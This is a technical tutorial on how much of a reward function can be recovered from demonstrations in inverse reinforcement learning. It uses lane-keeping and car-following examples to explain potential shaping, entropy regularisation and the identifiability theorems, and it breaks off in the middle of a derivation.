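# Recovering reward functions from demonstrations in continuous control: what can be identified, and how

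## The problem and the tools it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, which describes what an agent is trying to achieve, from the agent's recorded behaviour. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning, like the older field of optimal control, starts with this function and looks for behaviour that makes the total reward over time large. Control engineers call IRL inverse optimal control and usually speak of a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. The observed agent is called the expert, whether it is a person or an automatic controller, and a recorded sequence of its states and actions is called a demonstration.

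When a gust pushes a car half a metre to the left on a motorway, the driver steers back to the middle of the lane over the next few seconds. When the car ahead slows, the driver eases off until the gap is comfortable again. The driver could have returned to the centre sooner by turning the wheel harder, at the expense of a stronger sideways jolt, and could have restored the gap sooner by braking harder. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down as an explicit reward. Instruments can record the steering and the pedals, but an observer has to infer how the driver weighs the trade-offs.

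### States, actions and rewards

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define the state of a system as a minimal set of variables that, together with all future inputs, fixes the system's future. What belongs in it depends on the purpose. For a car finding its way through a city, position, orientation and velocity may be enough, while a racing team would need the tyres and suspension too. The action (engineers also say input or control) is whatever the driver sets: steering, throttle, brake. The dynamics are the rule that connects the two. In continuous time they give the state's rate of change,

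$$\dot x = f(x,u),$$

with $x$ for the state and $u$ for the action.

Two small models are enough for the motorway example. For lane keeping, let $x$ be the distance from the lane centre, and let the driver choose the sideways speed $u$ directly, so that $\dot x = u$. This model is crude, but it can be solved entirely by hand. For following another car, the state has two components, where $z_1$ is the gap minus the driver's preferred gap and $z_2$ is the rate at which the gap is growing. If the car ahead holds its speed and the driver's action $u$ is acceleration, then $\dot z_1 = z_2$ and $\dot z_2 = -u$.

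Recordings and computers work in discrete time, with a time step $h$ between samples. The dynamics then give the next state, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t,u_t)$, or a probability distribution over next states if they are random. The simplest conversion from continuous time is $F(x,u) = x + h f(x,u)$.

A policy is the rule the expert uses to pick an action in each state, and the choice may be random. The policy covers every state the car could be in, including ones the driver never reached, whereas a demonstration covers only the states along one path.

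The expert's aim is to make the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(x_t,u_t)$$

as large as possible. Here $r$ is the reward function, $T$ is the horizon (how many steps count) and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require either a finite horizon or $\gamma < 1$, since otherwise the sum may have no finite value. In continuous time an integral replaces the sum and $e^{-\beta t}$ replaces $\gamma^t$, where $\beta$ is a discount rate per second. The two match when $\gamma = e^{-\beta h}$. A driver with $\beta = 0.1$ has a discount factor of 0.990 at ten samples a second and 0.905 at one sample a second, so a discount factor means little until someone states the time step.

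The value function $V(x)$ is the best total future reward obtainable from state $x$. Over an infinite horizon it satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V(x) = \max_u \big\{\, r(x,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(x')] \,\big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. The best total from here is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted best total from wherever that action leads. Much of the difficulty of IRL is already visible in this line. The expert's choice depends on the sum in the braces, and an observer who sees only the choice cannot directly tell how much of its appeal was immediate and how much lay in the state it led to.

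### The linear-quadratic regulator

For most systems the Bellman equation has no solution in closed form. The great exception is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), in which the dynamics are linear, $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, and the cost is quadratic:

$$\int_0^\infty \big( x^\top Q x + u^\top R u \big)\, dt .$$

The matrix $Q$ sets the price of being away from the target and $R$ the price of effort. There is no discounting. As Gammelli and colleagues set out, under mild conditions the optimal policy is $u = -Kx$, with a constant gain $K = R^{-1}B^\top P$, and the matrix $P$ solves the Riccati equation

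$$A^\top P + PA - PBR^{-1}B^\top P + Q = 0 .$$

With a finite horizon, the policy has the same form, but its gain changes with time and approaches the constant gain when the end of the horizon is far away.

The scalar case shows where the equation comes from. Let $\dot x = ax + bu$, with cost $qx^2 + \rho u^2$ per second, and guess that the least total cost from $x$ is $px^2$. Over a very short time the cost the driver pays and the change in the cost still to come must cancel if the driver acts optimally, so

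$$0 = \min_u \big\{\, qx^2 + \rho u^2 + 2px(ax+bu) \,\big\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = -(bp/\rho)x$. Putting that back and dividing by $x^2$ leaves $q + 2ap - b^2p^2/\rho = 0$, which is the Riccati equation for one variable. Its positive root gives the gain

$$K = \frac{a + \sqrt{a^2 + b^2 q/\rho}}{b}.$$

For the lane model, $a=0$ and $b=1$, so $K = \sqrt{q/\rho}$. If $q=1$ and $\rho=4$, then $K = 0.5$, so a driver one metre off centre starts moving back at half a metre per second and is 0.37 metres off after two seconds. The total cost from one metre out is $p = 2$. If the road surface instead falls away on both sides of the lane centre, so that an uncorrected car drifts outward at half its offset per second, then $a = 0.5$ and a driver with the same cost uses a gain of $0.5 + \sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.21$.

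In discrete time the Riccati equation becomes

$$P = Q + A^\top P\,(A - BK),$$

with gain $K = (R + B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA$. For the flat lane sampled every $h$ seconds, $A=1$, $B=h$, and each step costs $h(qx^2+\rho u^2)$. The equation reduces to $P^2 = q(\rho + hP)$. At $h = 0.1$ this gives $P \approx 2.05$ and $K \approx 0.488$, slightly gentler than the continuous answer.

The car-following model has a less obvious lesson in it. Put a price $q_1$ on the squared gap error, $q_2$ on the squared rate of change of the gap and $\rho$ on squared acceleration. The entries of $P$ then satisfy, up to a sign that depends on which way the gap is measured, $p_{12}^2 = q_1\rho$ and $p_{22}^2 = \rho(q_2 + 2p_{12})$, and the driver's acceleration is

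$$u = \sqrt{\tfrac{q_1}{\rho}}\; z_1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{q_2}{\rho} + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{q_1}{\rho}}}\; z_2 .$$

Let $q_1 = 1$, $\rho = 100$ and $q_2 = 0$, so that the driver does not mind closing speed. The gains are 0.1 on gap error and 0.447 on closing speed. A driver at the desired gap who is closing at 2 metres per second still brakes at about 0.9 metres per second squared, because closing speed now means a gap error later. An observer who read the gains as preferences would wrongly conclude that the driver minds closing speed itself.

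### The question in reverse

In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked the inverse question of whether a given linear controller is optimal for any quadratic cost. Obermayer and Muckler's (1965) report for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, quotes his reason for asking: "We might thereby discover general properties shared by all optimal control laws." By their account, Kalman considered a completely controllable and observable linear plant with constant coefficients, one control variable and full measurement of the state. Under those conditions, an optimal controller must be stable, and a controller is optimal exactly when its feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components of the forward loop.

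Behaviour that looks sensible can fail to be optimal for the kind of cost an observer has in mind. Solving the scalar formula for the weights gives $q/\rho = K(K - 2a/b)$. On the sloping road, with $a=0.5$ and $b=1$, a driver with gain 0.75 gets back to the centre, since the offset shrinks at a rate of 0.25 per second. But the formula gives $q/\rho \approx -0.19$, which means the cost rewards being off centre. No cost of this form with a positive weight on offset explains that driver. To be optimal for such a cost, the driver must bring the car back faster than it would drift away if left alone.

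The question is meaningful only if the cost is restricted, because Obermayer and Muckler warn that every control system, even an unstable one, is "optimal" for some loss function. They computed the costs that would make published models of human tracking behaviour optimal. The results were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the hypothesis that human operators optimise.

In the 1970s, economists studied related questions, such as how to estimate preferences from a firm's changing demand for labour. In machine learning, the problem dates from Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised the rewards for which a known policy is optimal and derived three algorithms, the last of which needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. The key issue in every case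 was degeneracy, their term for the fact that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. To address it, they used a heuristic that picks the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

Three members of that large set need no theory to find. If the reward is zero everywhere, every action is optimal, and so the observed ones are. If a reward explains the behaviour, so does the same reward multiplied by any positive number; in the lane model only the ratio $q/\rho$ enters the gain, and a driver with weights 10 and 40 steers exactly like one with 1 and 4. And adding a constant to the reward in every state raises all totals equally and changes no choice. (This last needs a horizon that the driver cannot affect. If the driving stops on arrival, a constant bonus per second is a reason to dawdle.)

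### An expert who is not perfectly consistent

Real drivers do not do the same thing every time. Under a model of a perfect optimiser with a single best action in each state, one slip in a long recording has probability zero, and the model then has to reject a reward that is otherwise right. The usual alternative is an entropy-regularised expert, who chooses better actions more often but not always. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, define this expert as one who maximises

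$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\, r(x_t,u_t) + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|x_t)) \,\big].$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy in the current state, a measure of how spread out its choices are, and $\lambda$ is the temperature, which sets how much spread is worth. Write $Q_\lambda(x,u) = r(x,u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\lambda(x')]$ for the value of taking action $u$ now and behaving optimally afterwards (the letter is standard, and has nothing to do with the matrix $Q$ above). The maximum in the Bellman equation then gives way to a smooth version of itself,

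$$V_\lambda(x) = \lambda \log \sum_u e^{Q_\lambda(x,u)/\lambda},$$

and the optimal policy is

$$\pi(u|x) = e^{(Q_\lambda(x,u) - V_\lambda(x))/\lambda}.$$

This is the softmax policy, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. Suppose the driver can brake or hold speed, and the value of braking is higher by 1. The driver brakes 73% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 52% of the time at $\lambda = 10$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the driver fails to brake about once in 22,000 occasions. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the policy approaches that of a perfect optimiser.

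Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy bonus as a way of treating suboptimal actions as random mistakes. That is a strong assumption about people. A driver may misjudge the gap in the same way every time it rains, and the model can represent that error only as a preference or as extra noise.

With continuous actions an integral replaces the sum. In the lane model the result is a bell curve. Well before the end of a long undiscounted horizon, at $h=0.1$ and with the earlier weights, the part of $Q_\lambda$ that depends on the action is

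$$-(h\rho + h^2P)(u + Kx)^2 = -0.42\,(u + 0.488x)^2 .$$

The driver's sideways speed is therefore normally distributed around the LQR action, with variance $\lambda/0.84$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the standard deviation is about 0.11 metres per second.

The scatter provides information about the reward that a perfect optimiser's behaviour lacks. A zero reward would now produce uniformly random choices (or no well-defined policy, where the range of actions has no limit), so an observer can rule it out for any driver with a visible tendency. Multiplying both weights in the lane model by four leaves the average steering unchanged and halves the standard deviation, so the scatter also reveals the size of the reward, but only relative to the temperature $\lambda$. Four times the reward at four times the temperature produces the same behaviour as the original. The scale ambiguity therefore remains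 unless the observer knows the temperature or measures reward in units of it. The observer still can't identify a constant added to the reward, because it raises $Q_\lambda$ and $V_\lambda$ by the same amount and the policy depends only on their difference.

### Copying the driver and predicting the driver

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. If the goal is imitation, such as building a controller that drives this car on this road as the expert does, any reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour is enough, even if it differs from the expert's own. Cao and colleagues point out that this is a weak requirement, since a reward that is positive for the expert's action in each state and zero for every other action reproduces the behaviour perfectly.

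Predicting what the driver will do on a different road requires more than a reward that fits the demonstrations. On the flat lane, the original cost $x^2 + 4u^2$ and the cost $(u + 0.5x)^2$, which penalises any departure from the driver's observed behaviour, both make $u = -0.5x$ optimal. No recording of a perfect optimiser on that road can therefore separate them. On the road that slopes away from the centre, the two costs lead to different behaviour. Under the first, the gain rises to 1.21 and the car returns to the centre at a rate of 0.71 per second. Under the second, the gain stays at 0.5, which exactly balances the drift, so a car one metre off centre stays there indefinitely. Many other rewards fit the same policy, and the fit does not reveal that the second cost is useless on other roads.

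Economists know this as the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules shift when policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules fails just when a government wants to use it. Similarly, a heavier car or a wet road changes a driver's decision rule, as a new tax changes a firm's. Cao and colleagues cite the critique as the reason for wanting the specific reward.

Any attempt to learn what a person wants falls into the more demanding of these two cases. Steinhardt and Evans, on the AI Alignment Forum, discuss Stuart Russell's proposal to use IRL to teach artificial agents human values. Such agents would have different actions available and might act on a far larger scale than any person, so their circumstances would differ from the demonstrator's by much more than a change of road surface. Predicting the recorded behaviour well is therefore weak evidence that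 a model has identified the person's goals. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time, while a model with the right goal but a few small errors about how the person pursues it can predict less accurately.

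## What one expert's behaviour determines

Suppose an observer has watched an entropy-regularised driver long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state, and also knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature. Real recordings provide far less information than this, so more recordings of the same driving cannot resolve any ambiguity about the reward that remains in this case.

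Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards remain. Pick any function $v$ of the state. Then the reward

$$r(x,u) = \lambda \log \pi(u|x) + v(x) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(x')]$$

makes the observed policy $\pi$ optimal, and the driver's value function under that reward is $v$ itself. Every reward that makes $\pi$ optimal has this form for some $v$. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, $\gamma < 1$, and a policy that gives every action some positive probability.

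No other rewards fit, because an entropy-regularised driver's policy satisfies $\lambda \log \pi(u|x) = r(x,u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\lambda(x')] - V_\lambda(x)$, where $V_\lambda$ is the value function for $r$. Solving for $r$ gives the formula above with $v = V_\lambda$, so any reward that fits belongs to the family.

The converse needs more care, because a driver facing the constructed reward might turn out to have some value function other than $v$. Let $g(x) = (V_\lambda(x) - v(x))/\lambda$ be the discrepancy. Putting the constructed reward into the smooth Bellman equation leaves

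$$e^{g(x)} = \sum_u \pi(u|x)\, e^{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(x')]} .$$

The right-hand side is an average over the driver's actions. Let $m$ and $M$ be the smallest and largest values of $g$. Every exponent on the right is at least $\gamma m$, so at the state where $g = m$ we get $m \ge \gamma m$, and since $\gamma < 1$, $m \ge 0$. The same argument for $M$ gives $M \le \gamma M$, so $M \le 0$. Hence $g$ is zero everywhere, $V_\lambda = v$, and the softmax formula returns $\pi$.

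Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward is a list of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $k-1$ independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $nk - n(k-1) = n$ free values, which are the values of $v$ in each state. One of these $n$ directions, constant $v$, is harmless because it only adds a constant to the reward. The others change the preferences we would infer for the driver from the reward.

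Cao and colleagues also solved the problem numerically with 10 states, 5 actions and $\gamma = 0.95$. They fitted rewards using the exact policy and dynamics, starting from six random initial guesses. The fitted rewards reproduced the action probabilities with errors on the order of $10^{-4}$, but they did not match the true reward. The policy determined 40 independent combinations of the reward's 50 entries, and the remaining 10 degrees of freedom depended on the initial guess.

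What the policy does fix is easiest to see by comparing two actions in the same state:

$$r(x,u_1) - r(x,u_2) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(u_1|x)}{\pi(u_2|x)} - \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[v(x')\,|\,u_1] - \mathbb{E}[v(x')\,|\,u_2]\big).$$

The observer can measure the logarithm, but the bracket is unknown unless both actions lead to the same state. If a driver sometimes signals and sometimes doesn't before an identical lane change on an empty road, the observer can infer the difference in reward between signalling and not signalling directly from how often the driver does each. Steering is harder because its purpose is to change where the car ends up.

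Setting $v = 0$ gives the simplest member of the family, $r = \lambda \log \pi$. Every state is then worth the same to the driver, so actions differ only in their immediate reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a myopic expert by taking the probability of an action to be proportional to $e^{r}$.

### Potential shaping

The extra term $v(x) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(x')]$ was known before anyone proved this theorem. People who train reinforcement learning agents often add bonus rewards to speed up learning, but the bonuses sometimes teach the agent the wrong task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that the safe bonuses are those equal to the discounted change in some function of the state, called a potential. Adding such a bonus is called potential shaping.

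The reason is a telescoping sum. Along any path,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[v(x_t) - \gamma v(x_{t+1})\big] = v(x_0),$$

provided $\gamma^t v(x_t)$ dies away. Whatever the agent collects for being in a good state it has already paid on the way in. Only the value of the starting state survives, and the agent cannot change where it started. The two costs on the flat lane in the previous section are a case of this in continuous time: adding the rate of change of $2x^2$, which is $4xu$, to $x^2 + 4u^2$ gives $4(u+0.5x)^2$. The leftover factor of four is a change of scale.

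Ng, Harada and Russell ask which changes to the reward preserve the optimal policy whatever the dynamics, and find that only shaping and multiplication by a positive number do. Cao and colleagues fix one environment. This makes many more rewards consistent with the behaviour of a noiseless expert, but adds none for an entropy-regularised expert. In the entropy-regularised case, shaping is the only ambiguity if the temperature is known; otherwise the scale of the reward is also undetermined.

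### Two rewards for one driver

A driver changes the car's lane offset $x$ by an amount $u$ at each step, so the next offset is $x + u$. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. Under the observed policy, $u$ is normally distributed with mean $-0.5x$ and variance 0.5, so the driver removes half the offset at each step on average.

The logarithm of that policy is $-(u+0.5x)^2$ plus a constant. By the theorem with $v = 0$, the reward

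$$r_{\text{habit}} = -(u+0.5x)^2$$

fits. This can be checked without the theorem. Under $r_{\text{habit}}$ the driver can do equally well from any offset, so the future never favours one action over another, and the driver picks $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{-(u+0.5x)^2}$. That is the normal distribution above. I.e. a driver with this reward has no interest in the lane centre, only in steering by a certain rule.

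Now take $v(x) = -px^2$, so that being off centre is bad for the future. The theorem gives

$$-(u+0.5x)^2 - px^2 + 0.9p(x+u)^2 = -(0.25+0.1p)\,x^2 + (1.8p-1)\,xu - (1-0.9p)\,u^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes when $p = 1/1.8 \approx 0.556$, and what remains is

$$r_{\text{centre}} = -0.306\,x^2 - 0.5\,u^2 ,$$

an ordinary price on offset and an ordinary price on steering. To check it directly, suppose the value of being at $x$ is $-0.556x^2$ plus a constant. The value of steering by $u$ is then, up to a constant,

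$$-0.306x^2 - 0.5u^2 - 0.5(x+u)^2 = -(u+0.5x)^2 - 0.556x^2 .$$

The part that depends on $u$ is the same as before, so the policy is the same. The rest is $-0.556x^2$, which confirms the guess about the value. We therefore can't tell $r_{\text{habit}}$ from $r_{\text{centre}}$ by observing driving on this road, however much of it we observe.

Restricting the reward to a quadratic reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it. A quadratic in offset and steering has six coefficients, while a normal policy whose mean is a straight line in $x$ is described by three numbers, the slope and intercept of the mean and the variance. Three coefficients therefore remain free. In this symmetric example they are $p$, a constant, and the coefficient of a linear term, which symmetry sets to zero.

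The continuous problem differs from the finite one in that not every $p$ is allowed. With $p = 1$ the formula gives $-0.35x^2 + 0.8xu - 0.1u^2$. A driver who steers *outward* by $1.2x$ gets a reward of $0.466x^2$ and lands at $2.2x$, where steering outward in the same proportion gives 4.84 times as much. Discounting by 0.9 doesn't offset this growth, so the total is infinite and the observed policy isn't optimal. This happens when $p$ exceeds $31/36 \approx 0.86$, where the reward becomes positive for some combinations of $x$ and $u$. Cao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no policy earns an infinite reward. The problem does not arise on a road of finite width.

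The inferred reward also depends on the discount factor, which the theorem assumes is known but the recording does not provide. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same steps give $-0.75x^2 - 0.5u^2$ as the reward without a cross term. The inferred penalty for being off centre more than doubles, although the observed driving is the same.

Next, halve the effect of steering, so that the next offset is $x + 0.5u$. Under $r_{\text{habit}}$ nothing changes: the driver still applies $u = -0.5x$ on average, a gain of 0.50, and now removes only a quarter of the offset per step. Under $r_{\text{centre}}$ the driver has to plan again. Let the value of being at $x$ be $-Px^2$ plus a constant. The best average action minimises $0.5u^2 + 0.9P(x+0.5u)^2$, which gives a gain

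$$K = \frac{0.9P}{1+0.45P}.$$

Substituting that action gives a minimum of $Kx^2$, so $P = 0.306 + K$. Eliminating $K$ leaves $0.45P^2 - 0.0375P - 0.306 = 0$, whose positive root is $P \approx 0.867$, so $K \approx 0.56$.

As on the sloping road, only the driver who cares about the centre adjusts to the new dynamics. The two predictions differ more in variance than in average. The variance is 0.50 under $r_{\text{habit}}$ and about 0.72 under $r_{\text{centre}}$, because a random twitch of the wheel now displaces the car less.

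Potential shaping is safe in every environment, but the two rewards differ by $v(x) - 0.9\,v(x+u)$, which is potential shaping only when $x+u$ is the car's next offset. Under the new steering it no longer is, so the two rewards give different predictions. If the observer had written the term as $v(x) - 0.9\,v(x')$, with $x'$ the actual next offset, it would still be shaping under the new steering and would change no prediction. The observer can't tell from the recording which version the driver has in mind.

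The problem is not special to this example. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered small changes to the dynamics, together with changes to any limits on the expert's behaviour. They proved that the rewards recovered from an entropy-regularised expert all agree on the optimal behaviour under every such change only if they differ by nothing more than a constant. Shrinking the range of new dynamics does not help. Particular changes can still be harmless. Random gusts that add to the offset, for instance, shift $\mathbb{E}[v(x')]$ by the same amount for every action, so $r_{\text{habit}}$ and $r_{\text{centre}}$ keep predicting the same steering. (Watching two experts with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors can remove the ambiguity.)

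### General continuous spaces

The proof above used finite sums and a smallest value of $g$, but a car has infinitely many possible positions and steering angles. Cao and colleagues wrote that their results largely carry over to such continuous spaces with some technical care. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a proof for general state and action spaces, including spaces of real vectors. The proof assumes a finite horizon and a bounded reward function, which may change from one time step to the next. It measures entropy against a fixed reference measure of finite total size, such as length along a bounded range of steering angles.

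Under these conditions, two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when their difference is the sum of a potential shaping term, whose potential may vary over time and is zero after the last step, and any function that is zero along almost every trajectory the expert produces. The earlier argument still applies to the states and actions that occur. If two rewards produce the same trajectories, the log-probabilities of actions under the two rewards agree at almost every such state and action. Subtracting one from the other shows that the rewards differ there by the shaping term, with $v$ equal to the difference of the two value functions.

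The second part is what the observer can't learn about the reward for actions that the expert never takes. Some of these gaps are trivial. For example, the probability of steering by exactly 0.1 is zero, so a reward of a thousand for that one angle would not change the expert's behaviour. The more important gaps are states that the car cannot reach from its starting points within the horizon, and actions outside the range that the reference measure covers. If every recording starts in the middle of the lane and lasts two seconds, the recordings do not constrain the driver's reward for being on the hard shoulder.

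In the same paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this blind region is the same for every bounded reward, because an entropy-regularised expert gives positive probability density to every action in the allowed range. An observer can therefore work out this region from the dynamics and the starting points, before knowing anything about the driver.

This result assumes perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour, though. At temperature 1, an action worth 20 less than its only alternative has a probability of about two in a billion. A driver who faced that choice ten times a second would take the worse action roughly once in a year and a half of nonstop driving. So although the behaviour in theory determines the reward for swerving into a barrier, in practice a recording will contain no such swerve to infer it from. The lane example also falls outside these assumptions because it has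 unbounded offsets and quadratic rewards, so it is best read as an approximation to a road with edges and a steering wheel with stops.

### Whole trajectories and single actions

The last theorem allows the reward to depend on time. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) kept a known finite horizon with no reward afterwards, but required the same reward at every step, and asked how much more the behaviour then determines. They call a model *weakly identifiable* if the behaviour determines the total reward of every possible trajectory from a given start, up to one constant added to all of them. They call it *strongly identifiable* if the behaviour determines the reward of every state-action pair, again up to one added constant.

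When the dynamics are deterministic and there is one starting state, weak identifiability always holds. The driver in effect chooses a whole trajectory. At temperature 1 and without discounting, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to $e$ raised to its total reward, so if one trajectory is twice as probable as another, its total reward is higher by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Potential shaping can be detected here because it would change the total by $v$ at the start minus $v$ at the end, and the driver has some control over where the trajectory ends.

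Getting from totals to single actions is a matter of linear equations. Kim and colleagues arrange them in a path matrix, with one row for each possible trajectory and one column for each state-action pair. Each entry counts how often the trajectory uses the pair, so the matrix times the list of single rewards gives the list of totals. Strong identifiability then requires that the columns be linearly independent. Take a car in the left of two lanes that makes two decisions, each time keeping its lane or changing:

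| Trajectory | Left, keep | Left, change | Right, keep | Right, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep, keep | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| keep, change | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| change, keep | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| change, change | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix is triangular with no zeros on the diagonal, so the four totals determine the four rewards one after another. The constant that the totals leave undetermined adds the same amount to each reward.

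Suppose a delivery van alternates between a depot and a customer, with a choice of two routes each way. Every four-step trajectory leaves the depot twice and the customer twice. Adding 1 to the reward of both routes from the depot and subtracting 1 from both routes from the customer therefore leaves every trajectory's total reward unchanged. A longer horizon doesn't help, because every loop the van can make has an even number of steps. If the trajectory has an odd number of steps, the amounts added and subtracted have to differ to keep the totals unchanged.

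This is the only obstacle, at least when every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other. For such systems, Kim and colleagues prove that a weakly identifiable model is strongly identifiable at some long enough horizon exactly when it is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. A single state in which the agent can stay put makes the model aperiodic, so they advise a neuroscientist who studies mice in a maze to let the mouse stand still. A car in the middle of its lane with the wheel straight is already in such a state.

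So should an observer of motorway driving expect to recover the whole reward? I think the derivation in Cao and colleagues shows why not. The last action of the drive has no future, so its probabilities reveal $r(x,u)$ up to an unknown function of the state, which is the value $V_{T-1}(x)$ with one decision left. The action before it does look ahead, by one step. Suppose that from the same state, $u_1$ leads to $x_1$ and $u_2$ leads to $x_2$. Then

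$$\gamma\,[V_{T-1}(x_1) - V_{T-1}(x_2)] = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_{T-2}(u_1|x)}{\pi_{T-2}(u_2|x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_{T-1}(u_1|x)}{\pi_{T-1}(u_2|x)} .$$

All the extra information comes from how behaviour changes as the end of the horizon approaches. A motorway recording usually stops because someone switched off the recorder, and the driver steers the same way in the last second as in the first. An observer who treats the end of the file as the end of the driver's horizon will find that the right-hand side is zero, conclude that all states are worth the same, and report $r_{\text{habit}}$. This conclusion would be an artefact of the assumed horizon, even though the mathematics is correct.

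Random dynamics can rule out even weak identifiability. In a counterexample from Kim and colleagues, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. If one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest, the agent cannot make reaching it more likely, so the optimal policy is to act uniformly at random, just as it would be if all states had equal rewards. The two rewards therefore produce the same behaviour, even though trajectories that visit the favoured state have higher totals under the first and equal totals under the second.

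The example also shows that a formula Kim and colleagues call a common misconception is wrong. In that formula, the probability of a trajectory is $e$ raised to its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of its random transitions. The formula would make trajectories through the favoured state more common, which no policy can do.

The reward can sometimes still be identified when transitions are random. Kim and colleagues left the stochastic case open, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to it. The conditions on loops still suffice if, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent effects on the next-state probabilities equals the number of possible next states. On the ice, all actions have the same effect, so there is only one linearly independent effect and the condition fails.

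### An expert without noise

Everything so far depends on randomness in the expert's choices. For an expert who always takes a best action, the 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives the full set of rewards that fit. Each consists of a shaping term $v(x) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(x')]$, for any $v$, with any nonnegative amount subtracted from each action the expert never takes.

In the system with 10 states and 5 actions, the noisy expert's policy fixed 40 of the 50 numbers in the reward. If a noiseless expert uses one action in each state, its policy fixes neither the 10 values of $v$ nor the 40 subtracted amounts, and constrains them only through 40 inequalities. In the lane example, the behaviour of a driver who always steers by exactly $-0.5x$ is consistent even with the reward $-|u+0.5x|$, whereas the behaviour of the driver with variance 0.5 and temperature 1 rules that reward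 out.

Only some departures from perfect optimisation reveal how much better one action is than another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a single choice between two actions with rewards 0 and 2. An entropy-regularised expert takes the better action 88% of the time, and an observer can recover the difference of 2 from the log-ratio of the frequencies. If a penalty of half the sum of the squared action probabilities replaces the entropy term, the expert always takes the better action, and the observer learns only that the difference is at least 1.

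Limits on behaviour have a similar effect. If a rule stops the entropy-regularised expert from taking the better action more than three-quarters of the time, the expert takes it exactly that often. An observer who doesn't know about the rule infers a difference of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, while one who does know can infer only that it is at least 1.1. Speed limits presumably constrain much recorded driving in this way.

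The extra precision from entropy regularisation therefore depends on the assumption that the scatter in the driver's actions follows from it. If the driver's hands are equally shaky everywhere, this does little harm, since it only rescales the inferred reward. But if they get shakier further from the centre, the observer will mistake this for a preference and infer that precise steering matters less there.

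## Which terms of a driving cost can be recovered

An observer who does not trust the scatter in a driver's actions can still use the average response, which in a linear-quadratic problem is the gain. The gain carries less information, so the observer has to assume more about the cost. Control engineers usually assume that the cost is quadratic, with no product of state and action, such as offset times steering. This rules out $(u+0.5x)^2$, the cost of a driver who only follows a steering rule, and in the lane model the only remaining solution is $q/\rho = K^2$. Motion along the road has one more state, and there the same assumptions do not fully determine the cost.

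### Position, speed and acceleration

Let $x$ be the position error, meaning how far the car is ahead of where the driver wants it, and let $v$ be the speed error, the rate at which $x$ changes. The driver controls acceleration, so $\dot x = v$ and $\dot v = u$. The cost per second is

$$q_1x^2 + 2q_{12}\,xv + q_2v^2 + ru^2 .$$

The observer knows the gain in $u = -k_1x - k_2v$ and wants the weights. Call the entries of the Riccati matrix $p_1$, $p_{12}$ and $p_2$. The optimal gain is $k_1 = p_{12}/r$ and $k_2 = p_2/r$, and the Riccati equation has three separate entries:

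$$q_1 = \frac{p_{12}^2}{r}, \qquad q_2 = \frac{p_2^2}{r} - 2p_{12}, \qquad q_{12} = \frac{p_{12}p_2}{r} - p_1 .$$

Substituting the gain gives

$$\frac{q_1}{r} = k_1^2, \qquad \frac{q_2}{r} = k_2^2 - 2k_1, \qquad \frac{q_{12}}{r} = k_1k_2 - \frac{p_1}{r} .$$

The number $p_1$ does not appear in the gain, so we can choose it to satisfy the last equation for any value of $q_{12}$. The driving therefore determines $q_1/r$ and $q_2/r$ but not $q_{12}$.

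This is because $2xv$ is the rate of change of $x^2$, so its integral over any drive that ends at the target is $-x(0)^2$, however the driver gets there.

Take the gain $(1,2)$ with $r=1$, which brings the car to the target without overshoot. The formulas give $q_1 = 1$ and $q_2 = 2$. For any $q_{12}$,

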